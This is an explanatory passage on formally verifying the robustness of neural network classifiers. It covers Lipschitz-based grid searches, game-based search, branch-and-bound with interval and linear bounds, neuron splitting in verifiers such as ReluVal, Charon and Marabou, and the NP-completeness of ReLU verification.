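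Multiplying the layers' maximum stretch factors can give a very loose bound on how fast the margin changes. In the three-unit network, the first layer stretches its input by √3, about 1.73, and the weights in the margin, 1 − 20h₁ + 40h₂ − 20h₃, can stretch that layer's output by up to 49. The product is about 85, although the margin never changes by more than 20 per unit of input. The product combines each layer's worst case, but in this network h₁, h₂ and h₃ rise together, so their effects partly cancel.

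If the constant is four times too large, the grid spacing must be four times as fine. This roughly quadruples the number of grid points for one input, and multiplies it by about 4^784, or 10^472, for 784 inputs.

The proof needs only a constant that holds inside the region, which may be much smaller than one that holds everywhere. For instance, every hidden unit of the three-unit network is zero between −0.5 and 0.5, so the scores do not change there. Wu and colleagues mention two tools, FastLip and CROWN, that compute bounds from a network's weights and the formulas of its layers.

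Another approach is to measure slopes between pairs of inputs and take the largest. This gives no proof, because the pairs may miss a steep stretch, so the largest measured slope can be below the true constant. For example, all nine test points in the opening section have a margin of 1, so the measured slope is zero, although the margin changes by 20 per unit elsewhere.

Ordinary numerical routines can also underestimate the constant. Brau and colleagues warn that the power method, a standard way to compute the largest singular value, approaches it from below, so stopping early gives too small a constant and too large a certified radius. Gram iteration avoids this problem by approaching the value from above.

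### Networks built with a known constant

Researchers can also train a network so that its constant is known in advance. If all its scores together form a function with constant L, the label is safe within

margin / (2^(1/q) · L), where 1/k + 1/q = 1

which for L2 is the margin divided by √2·L. Computing this radius takes one run of the network. In effect it is a grid with a single point, the original input, whose safe neighbourhood is wide enough to be useful by itself.

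Most of these networks have L = 1. Brau and colleagues describe three ways of keeping each layer within that limit:

- A penalty during training pushes the weight matrices towards orthogonal ones, which preserve lengths. The result is only close to orthogonal, so it does not strictly guarantee the constant.
- The training program adjusts free parameters, and a fixed formula turns them into a matrix that never stretches its input. Any values of the parameters give a valid layer.
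- The training program starts with orthogonal matrices and moves only along the set of orthogonal matrices.

A small Lipschitz constant doesn't guarantee a large certificate, since the margins may be small too, so developers train these networks with loss functions that reward wide margins. A large margin is also no evidence of robustness unless the constant is known to be small. Brau and colleagues use a CIFAR-10 image to compare an ordinary network, ResNet-56, with a network built to have L = 1. The margin of ResNet-56 starts at 10.2 and falls to zero within an L2 distance of about 0.07, while the other network has a certified radius of about 0.24.

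The same review reports that doubling the training set adds about 5 per cent of certified robust accuracy on CIFAR-10. Certified robust accuracy is the share of test images that the network labels correctly and certifies at a chosen radius.

This approach removes the search but works only for networks trained this way. It also suits some architectures better than others. Attention, the core operation of the transformers used for language, has no Lipschitz constant over unbounded inputs, and Brau and colleagues know of no transformer certified at radii comparable to those of convolutional networks. For an existing network, one must still choose between a loose Lipschitz constant and an analysis that takes more computation.

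### Searching the grid as a game

Wu and colleagues' program, DeepGame, searches the grid without checking every point. It first divides the pixels into features, as DLV divided its selected units. It can do this by ranking the pixels by how strongly they affect the output, or with SIFT, an image-processing method that finds distinctive patches without using the network.

Two players then take turns changing the image. Player I chooses a feature, and Player II raises or lowers one of its values by τ. A round ends when the label changes or the image leaves the region. To find the maximum safe radius, the players cooperate to reach an adversarial example at the smallest distance. They can reach every grid point, so optimal play gives exactly F, the distance to the nearest adversarial example on the grid.

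Game trees for images are too large to compute perfect play. Wu and colleagues estimate that the tree has roughly 1,000^20 positions for small images such as those in MNIST, and 50,000^100 for ImageNet. DeepGame therefore runs two searches, one to tighten an upper bound on the answer and another to tighten a lower bound.

Monte Carlo tree search supplies the upper bound. It starts from the original image and repeats four steps:

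1. Follow moves through the part of the tree built so far. Moves that have led to nearby adversarial examples are more likely to come up, but rarely tried ones get a share too.
2. At the end of that part, add the positions that the next moves can reach.
3. From each new position, play random moves until the round ends.
4. Record the distance reached, and update every position on the path back to the original image.

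The distance to the closest adversarial example found so far is the upper bound, which can only fall as the search continues. This bound is valid even if the Lipschitz constant is wrong.

DeepGame computes the lower bound with Admissible A*, a search whose estimate of the remaining distance is never too high. For each position x, it adds g(x)/H, the distance within which the label cannot change, to the distance travelled from the original image. It then expands the position with the smallest total. When it has explored every position up to a given depth without finding a label change, it raises the lower bound.

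This bound depends on how distance relates to depth. Wu and colleagues treat all positions at the same depth as equally far from the original, which is not true under L2. Two steps on one pixel cover a distance of 2τ, but one step on each of two pixels covers only 1.41τ. A sound bound must use the smallest distance that remains unexplored.

The lower bound also concerns grid points, and subtracting the covering radius turns it into a bound for all inputs. For a 784-pixel image under L2, that radius is 14τ. If the original image passes the condition in step 3, its margin already proves the label safe up to 14τ. To prove a larger radius, the search would have to check every grid point within 28τ, to a depth of about 784 moves, and find no label change. The first level alone has up to 1,568 moves. A shallow search of whole images under L2 therefore adds nothing to what the margin already proves.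 It can add more when only a few pixels may change, because the covering radius is then only a few steps.

DeepGame can also make the players compete, with Player I choosing the features that are hardest to exploit. The result measures how much an opponent must change the image to alter its label when someone else decides which part may change. Alpha-beta pruning, a search method used in chess programs, provides the lower bounds for this version.

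### How far the bounds converged

For an MNIST image of a 4, Wu and colleagues report an L2 upper bound of 2.84 and a lower bound of 0.012 after a few iterations. The nearest adversarial example could therefore be anywhere between these distances, which differ by a factor of about 240. They describe the inner radius as absolutely safe, but this holds only if the constant is valid and the grid spacing meets the condition. The paper assumes the constant instead of computing one.

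The competitive game gave a narrower range for a CIFAR-10 image of a ship, divided into ten features. The upper bound fell from 2.38 to 1.94, then 1.75, over three iterations, while the lower bound was 0.48. These figures measure the robustness of the hardest feature to exploit. They cannot be used as a maximum safe radius, which allows changes to all features at once.

The lower bounds were slow to compute because an iteration of Admissible A* could take hours once the tree had grown, whereas an iteration of Monte Carlo tree search typically took minutes. To see how the number of inputs affected the results, Wu and colleagues divided the image of the 4 into ten features and let the search change two of them at first and eventually all ten. They allowed 10 iterations of Monte Carlo tree search and 1,000 of Admissible A* each time. The gap between the bounds widened as they added features.

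Upper bounds were much easier to obtain. Wu and colleagues tested a network that had won a competition to recognise traffic lights in dashboard-camera images, with a score above 90 per cent. Each image had 37,632 input values, and changing an average of 4.85 of them was enough to change the label. In a test on 500 images that the network had not labelled green, the search changed every label to green. DeepGame was thus competitive with attacks at finding adversarial examples, but for a wide range of distances it had neither a proof nor a counterexample.

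### Searching one line at a time

A uniform grid places points as densely where the margin is large as where it is small. Ruan, Huang and Kwiatkowska (2018), in *Reachability Analysis of Deep Neural Networks with Provable Guarantees*, instead place each new point where the margin could be lowest. Their program, DeepGO, computes the minimum and maximum of an output over a box of inputs. If the output is the margin, a positive lower bound on its minimum certifies the box.

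With one input, let w(x) be the margin and K a constant that limits its change. Evaluating the network at a point y shows that w(x) ≥ w(y) − K|x − y| for every x. On a graph, this limit slopes down from the measured value on both sides. The limits from neighbouring points a and b meet at a height of

½(w(a) + w(b)) − ½K(b − a)

so the limits from all the points together form a sawtooth below the true curve. The lowest tooth gives a lower bound on the minimum, and the lowest value measured so far gives an upper bound. DeepGO evaluates the network at the bottom of the lowest tooth, which splits it into two shallower ones, and stops when the two bounds differ by no more than a chosen tolerance.

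Applied to the three-unit network with K = 20, this method keeps searching after the nine points that all have a margin of 1, because they are 0.25 apart and the teeth between them reach down to 1 − 2.5 = −1.5. One of the next points is 0.625, where the margin is −0.5 and the label is B. Over the smaller region from −0.5 to 0.5, seventeen evenly spaced points raise the bottoms of the teeth to 0.375, which certifies that region. In this flat stretch, the method uses the same points as a uniform grid. It uses fewer where the margin is large, because the teeth there soon rise above the lowest margin found elsewhere and it can stop adding points.

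For several inputs, DeepGO nests these searches. To evaluate one value of the first input, it finds the minimum over all the others by fixing a value of the second input, minimising over the rest, and so on down to the last. The total error is the sum of the errors at each level, so it grows only in proportion to the number of inputs. However, the number of network runs can grow exponentially. If each search needed ten points, eight inputs would take up to 10^8 runs. An adaptive version reduces this by working on whichever unfinished search looks most promising.

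Network size matters much less, because DeepGO only evaluates the network. Using networks with two inputs, Ruan and colleagues compared DeepGO with Reluplex and with Sherlock, a program that finds output ranges by solving optimisation problems with both integer and continuous variables.

| Network | Sherlock | Reluplex | DeepGO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hidden layer, 100 neurons | 1.9 s | 1 min 55 s | 0.4 s |
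| 1 hidden layer, 200 neurons | 2.4 s | 13 min 58 s | 1.0 s |
| 1 hidden layer, 1,000 neurons | 7 min 58 s | Timed out | 1.8 s |
| 6 hidden layers, 250 neurons | 9 min 48 s | Timed out | 15.1 s |

The times for Sherlock and Reluplex came from an earlier paper that used a more powerful computer, so DeepGO had no hardware advantage. However, having only two inputs suits DeepGO very well, because its running time depends mainly on the number of inputs.

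Ruan and colleagues trained seven networks, with between 5 and 19 layers, on MNIST images shrunk to 14 by 14 pixels. In each test they let only eight pixels vary, each over its full range from black to white. For one image of a 0, changing the eight pixels could reduce the network's confidence from 99.95 to 74.36 per cent at worst. The other classes then shared at most 25.64 per cent, so the label held even after allowing for the tolerance of 5 percentage points. On another image and set of eight pixels, a different network's confidence could fall to 1.8 per cent, which gave an adversarial example. No network was safe for every image and set of pixels tested. A "safe" result covers even large changes to the eight pixels, but only if the other 188 stay fixed.

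The proof also requires K to be valid. The search is sound with a valid K, but DeepGO's practical rule does not guarantee one. The rule takes the steepest slope between neighbouring points evaluated so far and multiplies it by a factor above 1. Ruan and colleagues argue that this estimate eventually exceeds the true constant, but only in the limit of infinitely many points, and the search may stop long before that. In the three-unit network, for example, the margin is 1 at both ends of the region from −1 to 1, so the first slope is zero and the rule gives K = 0. The sawtooth is then a flat line at 1, the two bounds agree, and the method would declare the region safe even though it contains points with label B.

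The later paper *Model-Agnostic Reachability Analysis on Deep Neural Networks* (2023) uses the same nested search and the same rule for updating K, so its results have the same gap unless something else establishes the constant.

### Changed pixels, video and text

The grid theorem does not cover Hamming distance, or L0, which counts how many inputs have changed, not by how much. *Global Robustness Evaluation of Deep Neural Networks with Provable Guarantees* (Ruan, Wu and colleagues, 2018) handles this distance with a separate search program, L0-TRE. The program tries every single pixel, then every pair, then every group of three. For each group, it runs the network on a grid of brightness values, many at once on a graphics processor, and finds the values that lower the network's confidence most. If no group of t pixels changes the label, the lower bound rises to t. To get an upper bound,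 the program combines the most damaging changes until the label flips, then removes the ones it doesn't need.

A Lipschitz constant limits how far the confidence could drop between the tested brightness values. The lower bound is proven only if the label's remaining lead over the other labels is larger than this possible drop, but the algorithm as described checks only whether the label changes at the tested values.

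The search is feasible because changing a few pixels is typically enough to change a label. A 28 by 28 image has 784 single pixels, 306,936 pairs and about 80 million groups of three, so the method would be impractical if a label change typically took twenty pixels. On MNIST images shrunk to 14 by 14, Ruan and colleagues processed single pixels in less than a tenth of a second per image. Their estimate of the maximum safe radius, averaged over 5,300 images, was 1.97 pixels after the single-pixel stage and 2.1 at the end of the search. For one image, chosen as a hard case, the reported uncertainty fell from 26 to 1 when the search moved from single pixels to pairs.

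*Robustness Guarantees for Deep Neural Networks on Videos* (Wu and Kwiatkowska, 2019) places the grid over optical flow, a description of how each pixel appears to move from one frame to the next. Player I chooses the flow between two frames, and Player II changes values within it. A gradient-based search computes the upper bounds, and Admissible A* computes the lower bounds. The networks combine convolutional layers, which process each frame, with recurrent layers, which track changes over time.

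Part of the proof is unfinished when the method moves from images to flow, because the Lipschitz condition limits the distance between videos, while the grid spacing is a distance between flows. Wu and Kwiatkowska note that the relation between the two distances depends on how a program extracts the flow, and they leave it open. A certificate would need a limit on how much a video can change when its flow changes by one grid step.

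La Malfa and colleagues applied the maximum safe radius to text in 2020. Text has no natural equivalent of a slightly brighter pixel, so researchers must also choose how to measure distance. Brau and colleagues describe a later method, by Abad Rocamora and colleagues, that measures distance in edits. It uses an extension of Levenshtein distance, which is the number of insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn one string into another. The method limits how much each layer's output can change per edit, so a single run of the network certifies a radius measured in edits.

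## How does splitting a region into smaller and smaller cells prove stability?

A grid proof needs a limit on how fast the scores change, and a limit that holds for a whole region is usually looser than necessary for most of it. Other methods avoid needing this limit by covering the region with small boxes of inputs, called cells, and using the network's weights to compute a lower bound on the margin in each cell. If the bound is positive, the label holds throughout the cell.

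### The loop

The verifier keeps a list of open cells, which at the start contains only the region itself. It then repeats these steps:

1. Take a cell from the list and compute a lower bound on the margin over it. If the bound is positive, close the cell.
2. Otherwise, look for an adversarial example inside the cell by testing its centre or running an attack. If one turns up, report it and stop.
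3. If the cell is still unsettled, cut it in two and put both halves on the list.

When the list is empty, the closed cells cover the whole region, which proves that the label holds there. This kind of search is called branch and bound. The proof is sound as long as the lower bounds are valid and the cells cover the region. A weak attack or a badly placed cut slows the search but cannot produce a false certificate. A negative lower bound is inconclusive, because the true minimum in the cell may still be positive.

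### Interval bounds

The simplest way to get a lower bound is interval arithmetic, which replaces each number in the network with a range. Adding two ranges adds their lower ends and their upper ends. Multiplying a range by a weight multiplies both ends, and swaps them if the weight is negative. ReLU replaces any negative end with zero. Applying these rules layer by layer is the simplest form of bound propagation.

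Take a network with one input whose margin is

m(x) = 0.25 + ReLU(x + 1) − 1.5·ReLU(x)

and a region from −1 to 1. Over the whole region, ReLU(x + 1) lies between 0 and 2, and ReLU(x) between 0 and 1. The lowest value these ranges allow is 0.25 + 0 − 1.5 = −1.25, so the verifier has to split.

| Cell | ReLU(x + 1) | ReLU(x) | Lower bound | True minimum | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 to 1 | 0 to 2 | 0 to 1 | −1.25 | 0.25 | Split |
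| −1 to 0 | 0 to 1 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 | Closed |
| 0 to 1 | 1 to 2 | 0 to 1 | −0.25 | 0.75 | Split |
| 0 to 0.5 | 1 to 1.5 | 0 to 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | Closed |
| 0.5 to 1 | 1.5 to 2 | 0.5 to 1 | 0.25 | 0.75 | Closed |

Three closed cells certify the region.

The first bound is so low because it combines ReLU(x + 1) = 0, which occurs only at x = −1, with ReLU(x) = 1, which occurs only at x = 1. Interval arithmetic keeps the range of each term but loses the fact that both depend on the same x. This error, called the dependency problem, shrinks with the cell because the bound then combines values from points that are closer together.

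*Formal Security Analysis of Neural Networks using Symbolic Intervals* (Wang, Pei and colleagues, 2018) illustrates splitting with a toy network that steers an aircraft. The distance x to another aircraft lies between 4 and 6, and its angle of approach y between 1 and 5. Two hidden units compute 2x + 3y and x + y, and the output is the first minus the second. Interval arithmetic bounds the output between 0 and 22, too wide a range to prove that the output never exceeds 20. Splitting the range of angles at 3 gives bounds of 2 to 16 for the smaller angles and 6 to 20 for the larger ones, which proves that the output never exceeds 20.

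### Cells around test points

*Output Reachable Set Estimation and Verification for Multi-Layer Neural Networks* (Xiang, Tran and Johnson, 2017) presents an earlier method that runs the network at the centre of each cell, then bounds how far any other output from that cell can be from the result. The bound is the network's maximum sensitivity at the centre, defined as the largest change in its output when the input moves by at most δ, with δ set to half the cell's width.

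This resembles the Lipschitz argument for grids, but the limit applies to one cell at a time, so it can be small where the network is nearly flat. The method computes the limit layer by layer, using the largest change in any unit of one layer as the amount by which every input to the next layer may change.

Using one number for a whole layer loses precision. In the worked example, the cell from −1 to 0 has its centre at −0.5, where the margin is 0.75. Within the cell, ReLU(x + 1) can change by 0.5 and ReLU(x) cannot change, but maximum sensitivity allows both to change by 0.5. The margin could then fall by (1 + 1.5) × 0.5 = 1.25, which gives a lower bound of −0.5. Interval arithmetic gives a lower bound of 0.25 for the same cell, which certifies it. Certifying the whole region with maximum sensitivity takes seven equal cells. Huang and colleagues report that Xiang's group applied the method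 to a model of a robotic arm with two joints.

Using equal cells wastes computation where the margin is large. Simulation-guided partitioning, which Everett and colleagues refined in 2020, uses test runs to decide which cells to split. The test outputs show part of the network's actual output range. If a cell's computed bounds lie inside that part, splitting the cell cannot improve the estimate of the overall range, so the method does not split it. At each step, a greedy version splits the cell whose bounds extend furthest beyond the outputs seen so far.

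The same comparison can show that a minimum is exact. In the worked example, a test at x = −1 gives a margin of 0.25, and none of the three closed cells has a lower bound below 0.25, so the minimum is exactly 0.25. Certifying stability doesn't require the exact minimum, because a cell can close as soon as its lower bound is above zero.

### Symbolic and linear bounds

A verifier needs fewer cells when its output bounds are tighter. ReluVal, a verifier built by Wang and colleagues, tightens them by passing formulas through the network instead of ranges wherever it can. In the steering example, it subtracts x + y from 2x + 3y to get x + 2y, then puts in the ranges. The result lies between 6 and 16, which proves the property without splitting the region. Wang and colleagues report that these symbolic intervals reduced the error in the output bounds by 85.67 per cent compared with plain interval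 arithmetic.

ReluVal can keep a formula intact only if the ReLU is active throughout the cell. If the ReLU's input can be positive or negative, ReluVal replaces at least part of the formula with constants. In the worked example, both units are active from 0 to 1, so the margin there is 1.25 − 0.5x. This is at least 0.75, so ReluVal proves the cell stable without splitting it. Over the whole region, x changes sign, so ReluVal can bound ReLU(x) only between 0 and 1, and its lower bound on the margin is −1.25 again.

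A straight line loses less than a constant. If the input z of a ReLU lies between l and u, with l negative and u positive, then

αz ≤ ReLU(z) ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l)

for any α from 0 to 1. The upper line joins the two ends of the ReLU's graph. In the worked example, l is −1 and u is 1, so ReLU(x) is at most (x + 1)/2. Substituting this into the margin gives

m(x) ≥ 0.25 + (x + 1) − 0.75(x + 1) = 0.25 + 0.25(x + 1)

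which is never below 0.25 in the region. A single cell is now enough.

*Efficient Formal Safety Analysis of Neural Networks* (2018) introduced linear bounds of this type in a verifier called Neurify, and reported that they cut 59.64 per cent more of the overestimation on average than symbolic intervals. Later verifiers also tune α separately for each unit to raise the final bound. Tuning cannot remove all the error, because a straight line cannot follow the bend in a ReLU, and errors from early layers grow as they pass through later ones. The verifier usually still has to split in larger networks.

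### Choosing where to cut

A cell can be split along any of its inputs. To choose one, ReluVal computes bounds on the output's slope with respect to each input within the cell. It multiplies the steepest slope within those bounds by the cell's width along that input, then splits the input with the largest product. It may therefore leave an input unsplit if that input has a wide range but little effect on the output.

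ReluVal also uses the slopes to avoid some splits. If the output can only rise, or only fall, as an input increases, the output's extreme values occur at the ends of that input's range, so ReluVal checks the two ends and never splits that range. In the worked example, the slope from 0 to 1 is always −0.5, so checking the two ends is enough for that cell.

ReluVal tests the midpoint of each open cell for a counterexample. It can continue after finding one, to separate the parts of the region that it can prove safe from those that contain counterexamples. It rounds every bound outward so that rounding errors cannot shrink a range. Liu and colleagues note that ReluVal accepts only boxes as input regions. This suits L∞ regions, but an L2 region has to be enclosed in a larger box.

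Wang and colleagues tested ReluVal on ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. The system has 45 networks, each with six hidden layers of 50 ReLU units and five inputs, such as the distance to the other aircraft and the speeds of both. ReluVal settled all the properties they tried and was on average 200 times as fast as Reluplex. It proved one property within four hours on an eight-core machine, whereas Reluplex timed out on it after more than five days. Some of this advantage may come from parallel computing, since ReluVal can check separate cells on separate cores and Reluplex is hard to divide in this way.

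These networks are well suited to input splitting because they have only five inputs. On a digit classifier with 784 inputs and two hidden layers of 512 units, ReluVal proved 39.4 per cent of 5,000 randomly chosen test images robust at an L∞ radius of 5, presumably on the 0 to 255 brightness scale.

### When does the loop end?

In the worked example, the true margin is never less than 0.25. Each hidden unit's range is at most as wide as the cell, and the weights on the two units are 1 and −1.5, so interval arithmetic gives a margin range at most 2.5w wide for a cell of width w. This range contains the true margin at every point of the cell, so its lower end is at most 2.5w below any of those values. If w is less than 0.1, the lower end is therefore above zero and the cell closes.

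The same reasoning works for any network whose bounds tighten in proportion to cell width. Once the cells are narrow enough compared with the minimum margin, the verifier can prove all of them stable. Wang and colleagues state that if each input's range has width w and the verifier cuts it into N equal pieces, the computed output range is at most 2Lw/N wider than the true one, where L is a constant of the interval computation. Cutting d inputs this way produces N^d cells, although the formula printed in the paper combines only N of them.

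The guarantee overestimates the number of cells needed. In the worked example, 21 equal cells would be narrow enough to satisfy it, but the loop needed only three.

If the minimum margin is negative, the loop also ends, as long as it eventually splits every open cell. The margin is continuous, so all inputs close enough to an adversarial example are adversarial too. Splitting therefore eventually produces a cell that contains only adversarial inputs, and testing any point in it ends the search.

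If the minimum margin is exactly zero, the loop may never end. For example, suppose the margin is ReLU(x − 1/3) + ReLU(1/3 − x), the distance from x to 1/3, and the region is [0, 1]. Repeated halving never places an endpoint or midpoint at exactly 1/3, so one cell always has 1/3 inside it. That cell's lower bound is zero, but the margin at its midpoint is positive. The verifier can neither close the cell nor find the tie, so it keeps halving.

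### Accepting near misses

*Optimization and Abstraction* (Anderson, Pailoor and colleagues, 2019) solves this problem by slightly changing the stopping rule. Its verifier, Charon, searches each cell for the point with the lowest margin using projected gradient descent, an attack that repeatedly steps in the direction that lowers the margin while staying in the cell. Under the modified rule, Charon reports a counterexample if the margin it finds is at most δ, a small positive number that the user chooses, whereas the original rule required a margin of zero or less.

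In the previous example, if δ = 0.01, a verifier that halves cells and tests midpoints would stop after five halvings. The midpoint would then be 0.328, which is 0.005 from 1/3.

Anderson and colleagues prove that the modified loop always ends if each split reduces the cell's diameter by at least some fixed proportion and the diameter of the computed set of outputs is at most a constant K times the cell's diameter. Charon stops if the margin at the point it tests is δ or less. If the margin there is above δ, it can fall by at most 2K times the cell's diameter elsewhere in the computed set, because that set contains the scores at the tested point. Once the cell is small enough for this fall to be less than δ, the margin is positive throughout the set, which proves the cell robust. The argument works for any tested point, so termination doesn't depend on how good the attack is.

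To meet the first condition, the verifier has to cut the wide inputs regularly as well as keep each cut away from the edge of the cell. Anderson and colleagues say that keeping the cut away from the edge is enough, but if the verifier keeps cutting the same input, the widths of the others stay the same and the diameter soon almost stops shrinking.

The modified loop is δ-complete, meaning it either certifies the region or returns a point whose margin is at most δ. Here δ is a difference in scores, not a distance between inputs. Certificates remain sound, but a reported counterexample may be a false alarm. In the worked example, with δ = 0.3, Charon would report x = −1, where the margin is 0.25 and the label is unchanged. Running the classifier at the reported point shows whether the label changes, and a smaller δ makes false alarms rarer.

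Charon also uses the result of a failed attack to choose where to cut the cell and which type of bound to compute. The choice depends on the lowest margin found, the slope at that point, the point's distance from the centre of the cell, and the cell's average width. Charon can use plain intervals or zonotopes, which are symmetrical many-sided shapes that preserve some of the links between units. It can also keep several shapes separate instead of merging them into one, which is more precise but slower.

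In one example, Charon has to prove that a small network gives the same label to all inputs with both coordinates between 0.3 and 0.7. Zonotopes cannot prove this for the whole square, so Charon cuts it at 0.5 along the first coordinate and can then prove it for one half. It cuts the other half at 0.42 along the second coordinate, then uses intervals to prove it for one piece and zonotopes for the other.

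Anderson and colleagues automatically tuned the rule for these choices on just 12 properties of the ACAS Xu networks, which have five inputs. The rule carried over to image classifiers with hundreds or thousands of inputs. On 602 problems from seven such classifiers, Charon solved 2.6 times as many as ReluVal and 16.6 times as many as Reluplex.

### Splitting neurons instead of inputs

Like the number of grid points, the number of cells grows quickly with the number of inputs. Cutting the range of each of the 784 pixels in an MNIST image once gives 2^784 cells. A proof may not need all of them, but halving one pixel's range leaves the other 783 ranges unchanged, so the cell's bound hardly improves.

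A neuron split divides the problem into two cases, one where a hidden ReLU is active and one where it is inactive. Only unstable neurons, whose input can be positive or negative in the region, need splitting. *Learning to Split* (Swisa and Katz, 2025) explains that a network whose ReLUs are all fixed reduces to a single linear formula, which is easy to check exactly. N unstable neurons give at most 2^N cases, so the search always ends if the verifier solves each final case exactly, even when the minimum margin is zero. According to *Learning Lookahead Lemmas for Neural Network Verification* (Davis and Wu, 2026), Bunel and colleagues set out branch and bound for these networks in a common form in 2020.

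The order of the splits matters a great deal. Swisa and Katz give an example with two inputs, x₁ from −1 to 1 and x₂ from 0 to 1, and the output

−ReLU(2x₁) + ReLU(x₁ − x₂)

The verifier must determine whether the output can be −0.5 or lower. Suppose it splits first on the left-hand unit. If that unit is inactive, x₁ is at most zero, and so is x₁ − x₂. The other unit is therefore also inactive and the output is zero, so the verifier can rule out this case. If it splits first on the right-hand unit, it cannot rule out either case, because both contain inputs with an output below −0.5. When the right-hand unit is inactive, the left-hand unit can still be active or inactive, so the verifier may have to split again.

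A neuron split can also fail to improve the bound. For example, the margin might be 0.5 − x + 2·ReLU(x), with x between −1 and 1. When the ReLU is inactive, x is at most zero and the margin is 0.5 − x, so the minimum is 0.5. But simple bound propagation only sets the ReLU to zero and doesn't restrict x to match. It still uses the full range from −1 to 1, which gives a lower bound of −0.5.

β-CROWN, a method from 2021, brings that information into the bound, as Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett (2026), in *Closing the Loop*, explain. It adds a multiple of the condition to the margin. In this example, it adds βx, where β is zero or more. Since x is at most zero when the neuron is inactive, βx is never positive there, so a lower bound on 0.5 − x + βx is also a lower bound on the margin. With β = 1, the x terms cancel and the bound is 0.5 over the whole range. Any β of zero or more is sound,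 so the verifier can adjust β and α together to find the highest bound. (In a network this small, setting α to 0.5 gives the same bound without a split.)

Neuron splits made complete verification practical for larger image classifiers. In *Efficient Neural Network Verification via Adaptive Refinement and Adversarial Search*, Henriksen and Lomuscio describe VeriNet, which estimates how much error each unit adds to the output bounds and splits the one with the greatest effect. If the linear bounds don't rule out a counterexample, VeriNet starts an attack from the candidate input. On MNIST networks, it was about ten times as fast as earlier complete methods on safe cases and about a thousand times as fast on unsafe ones. The gain is much larger on unsafe cases because the attack can end the search as soon as it finds one adversarial example. VeriNet also verified CIFAR-10 networks with more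 than 50,000 ReLU units.

### Recent ways of choosing splits

Most verifiers choose splits by a fixed rule, but Swisa and Katz used reinforcement learning to train a program to choose them. The program first imitates existing rules and then learns from its own choices, receiving a penalty for each split based on how much further searching that split causes. They added it to Marabou and tested it on ACAS Xu, including about 3,000 local robustness queries at L∞ radii of 0.08 to 0.1.

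The average time on the robustness questions fell from 349 seconds with the best fixed rule to 328, a reduction of about 6 per cent, and timeouts fell from 144 to 122. The paper's largest reported reduction, 56 per cent, is relative to the weakest rule. The program also needs about two hours of training on questions of the same kind, so it saves time overall only when there are many to answer.

The rules for choosing splits can also help to avoid splitting. *Neural Network Verification using Partial Multi-Neuron Relaxation* (Shmuel and Katz, 2026) uses these rules to find units whose individual bounds are too loose, then bounds several of these units together. Joint bounds capture relationships between units that separate bounds miss, but computing them for every unit takes a lot of computation. Adding them for a few units let Marabou solve 49 per cent more local robustness questions on MNIST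 networks.

Other researchers use both kinds of split in one search. *BernBRS* (Albool and Shoukry, 2026) scores every input and every neuron by how much splitting it should narrow the gap between the upper and lower bounds, then makes the split with the largest predicted effect. Akinwande and colleagues combine neuron splits with splits of the state of a network-controlled physical system. Neither group tested local robustness of ordinary classifiers. Albool and Shoukry look for all the inputs that lead to a given set of outputs, in networks that use polynomials instead of ReLUs, and Akinwande and colleagues check whether a controlled system reaches its goal safely.

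### Reusing results

A verifier often proves nearly the same thing many times in different branches. To reduce this repetition, Davis and Wu's program tests each unstable neuron before the search starts. It temporarily fixes the neuron as active and then as inactive, and runs a quick bound computation each time. If one state is impossible, the program fixes the neuron in the other for the whole search. If one state forces another neuron into a particular state, the program records the link. In Swisa and Katz's example, it would record that the right-hand unit is inactive whenever the left-hand one is. Later, the verifier can discard any branch that contradicts these links without computing new bounds.

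Davis and Wu added this step to Marabou and to α-β-CROWN, a verifier that runs bound propagation on graphics processors. Both verifiers already learned from branches they had ruled out, so the table shows the added effect of the exploration.

| Verifier and test set | Properties proved, before and after | Timeouts, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Marabou, ACAS Xu | 99, 124 | 40, 15 |
| Marabou, MNIST | 102, 137 | 122, 85 |
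| Marabou, SafeNLP (text) | 242, 266 | 238, 235 |
| α-β-CROWN, CIFAR CNN-A-Adv | 91, 92 | 9, 8 |
| α-β-CROWN, CIFAR CNN-A-Mix | 88, 90 | 18, 16 |
| α-β-CROWN, CIFAR CNN-B-Adv | 95, 97 | 35, 33 |
| α-β-CROWN, TinyImageNet | 131, 135 | 26, 22 |

The gains were large for Marabou and small for α-β-CROWN. The step helps more with proofs than with finding counterexamples. On the text networks, Marabou found 575 counterexamples with the step and 596 without it, which Davis and Wu attribute to a change in the search order.

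Results can also carry over from a cell to the smaller cells inside it. If a verifier has shown that no adversarial example in a cell makes unit 3 active and unit 8 inactive, the same is true in every part of that cell. Elsaleh, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Incremental Neural Network Verification via Learned Conflicts*, store such combinations and reuse them. Their version of Marabou tries to settle a cell by neuron splits within a time limit. If it runs out of time, it halves the cell along its widest input and starts again on each half, with a longer limit and the combinations already ruled out.

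This cut the average time from 84.1 to 43.9 seconds on 491 questions about a controller for docking a spacecraft, all of which needed input splits.

The same idea speeds up the binary search for the maximum safe radius. A combination ruled out at one radius is also ruled out at every smaller radius, because the smaller region lies inside the larger. It may still be possible at a larger radius, so the verifier must record the radius at which it ruled out each combination. On 1,000 MNIST images and a network with two hidden layers of 256 units, reusing these combinations cut the average time from 315.6 to 233.5 seconds. With reuse, Marabou found the radius to within 0.001 before the timeout for 185 images, up from 160.

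## For which inputs and perturbations does refinement finish in practice?

Whether input splitting finishes depends largely on how many inputs can vary. Halving the range of each of n inputs once gives 2^n cells, which is 32 cells for five inputs and 1,048,576 for 20. With five inputs, that many cells are enough to divide each range into 16 pieces.

### NP-completeness and the single case

Splitting neurons instead of inputs still leads to exponential growth in the worst case. Katz and colleagues, who developed Reluplex, proved in 2017 that verifying ReLU networks is NP-complete, so no known algorithm is fast on every network. Liu, Xing and colleagues (2022) note in *Abstraction and Refinement* that the problem is NP-complete even for simple networks and properties.

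A set of test problems shows where the difficulty comes from. It belongs to VNN-COMP, an annual competition between verifiers, and Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, describe how it turns logical formulas into networks. Each formula is a list of clauses such as "a or not b or c", all of which must be true at once. Each variable becomes an input between 0 (false) and 1 (true). One way to represent this clause is with the hidden unit

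ReLU(1 − a − (1 − b) − c)

which is 0 if the clause is true and 1 if it is false. Setting every input to 0.5 would also make the unit zero, so the network needs a way to reject values between 0 and 1. It can compute ReLU(a) − ReLU(2a − 1) for each input, which is zero only when the input is exactly 0 or 1. An input that makes all these quantities zero exists only if some choice of true and false satisfies the formula. A fast verifier for all ReLU networks would therefore also be a fast solver for all such formulas, which nobody has found.

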